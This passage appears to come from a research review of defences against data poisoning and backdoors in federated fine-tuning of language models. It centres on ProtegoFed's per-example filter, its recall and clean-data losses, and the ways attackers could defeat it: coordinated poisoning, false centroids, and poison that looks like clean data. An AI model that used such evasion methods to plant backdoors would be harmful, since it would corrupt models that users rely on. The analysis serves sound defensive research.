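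On completely clean data, ProtegoFed lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. It discarded more clean examples when the amount of poison varied greatly between clients. On the NQ dataset, recall was still about 98%, but roughly half of the discarded examples were clean.

*GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had a similar problem on WebQA with centralised data. Its filter caught every poisoned example, but 42% to 46% of the examples it discarded were clean. The filter scores each example without comparing it with the others, so a federated version might not need centroids from other clients.

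ProtegoFed requires the centroids of clients with mostly clean data to form the largest group, though not necessarily a majority. This replaces the assumption that most clients are honest. In one test, 40% of clients had mostly clean data, and two attackers had each poisoned 70% of the data at a different 30% of clients. Recall was 98.8% with the shared centre and 11.1% without it. If one attacker had poisoned all the heavily affected clients in the same way, the centre would probably have fallen among those clients' centroids, and clients would have kept poisoned examples instead of clean ones.

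The attacks were also fairly easy to recognise, because every poisoned answer in the main tests ended with the same sentence about a malicious link. A simple search for repeated sentences might have found many of these answers. When the researchers linked one trigger to four different answers, recall fell to 62%. But this backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence, so the test does not show how ProtegoFed would handle a varied attack that works.

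Poisoned examples that look like ordinary data are hard to detect from their content. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 such examples with 5,040 clean ones from a mathematics dataset. Most settings of three text-anomaly detectors and a language model acting as judge found none of the poisoned examples. These tests did not include a gradient-based filter.

### The four demands applied to examples

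A defence must still preserve clean accuracy and keep backdoor success low, because both are measured on the finished model, whatever the filter removes. Instead of catching every malicious update, it must now remove enough poisoned examples before training. Recall alone cannot show whether it has removed enough, because a filter with 99% recall leaves about 10 of 1,000 poisoned examples but about 1,000 of 100,000. The findings of Souly and colleagues suggest that the number left is what matters.

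A defence that filters individual examples must keep honest clients' clean ones. This suits honest clients with some poisoned examples better than filtering out whole clients, since they can still contribute most of their data. But the filter could accept a client and still discard nearly all its unusual examples, so researchers should report how many clean examples each client loses.

### What clients must do, and could refuse to do

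ProtegoFed requires every client to analyse its own data, send an accurate centroid and delete the examples the filter flags. The analysis took about 13 seconds in the paper's timing test. The centroid is equivalent to an average gradient, so it can reveal information about a client's data, much as an ordinary update can. The server must see each centroid separately, but it does not need to inspect later updates, so secure aggregation could still protect those.

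A malicious client could skip the analysis, keep the flagged examples or send a false centroid, and the server could not check. Running the filter and the training inside secure enclaves might prove that a client had followed the procedure, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

The experiments did include malicious clients who refused to filter, sent the average of their poisoned examples as a centroid and uploaded backdoored updates. When 40% of clients did this, the honest clients still detected 99.5% of the poisoned examples in their own data. But the backdoor still succeeded 40.3% of the time, because nothing kept the malicious updates out of the average of client updates.

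Adding FreqFed reduced it to 0%, although FreqFed alone had left it at about 98%. Once the honest clients had cleaned their data, the malicious clients again formed a separate minority that the server could reject.
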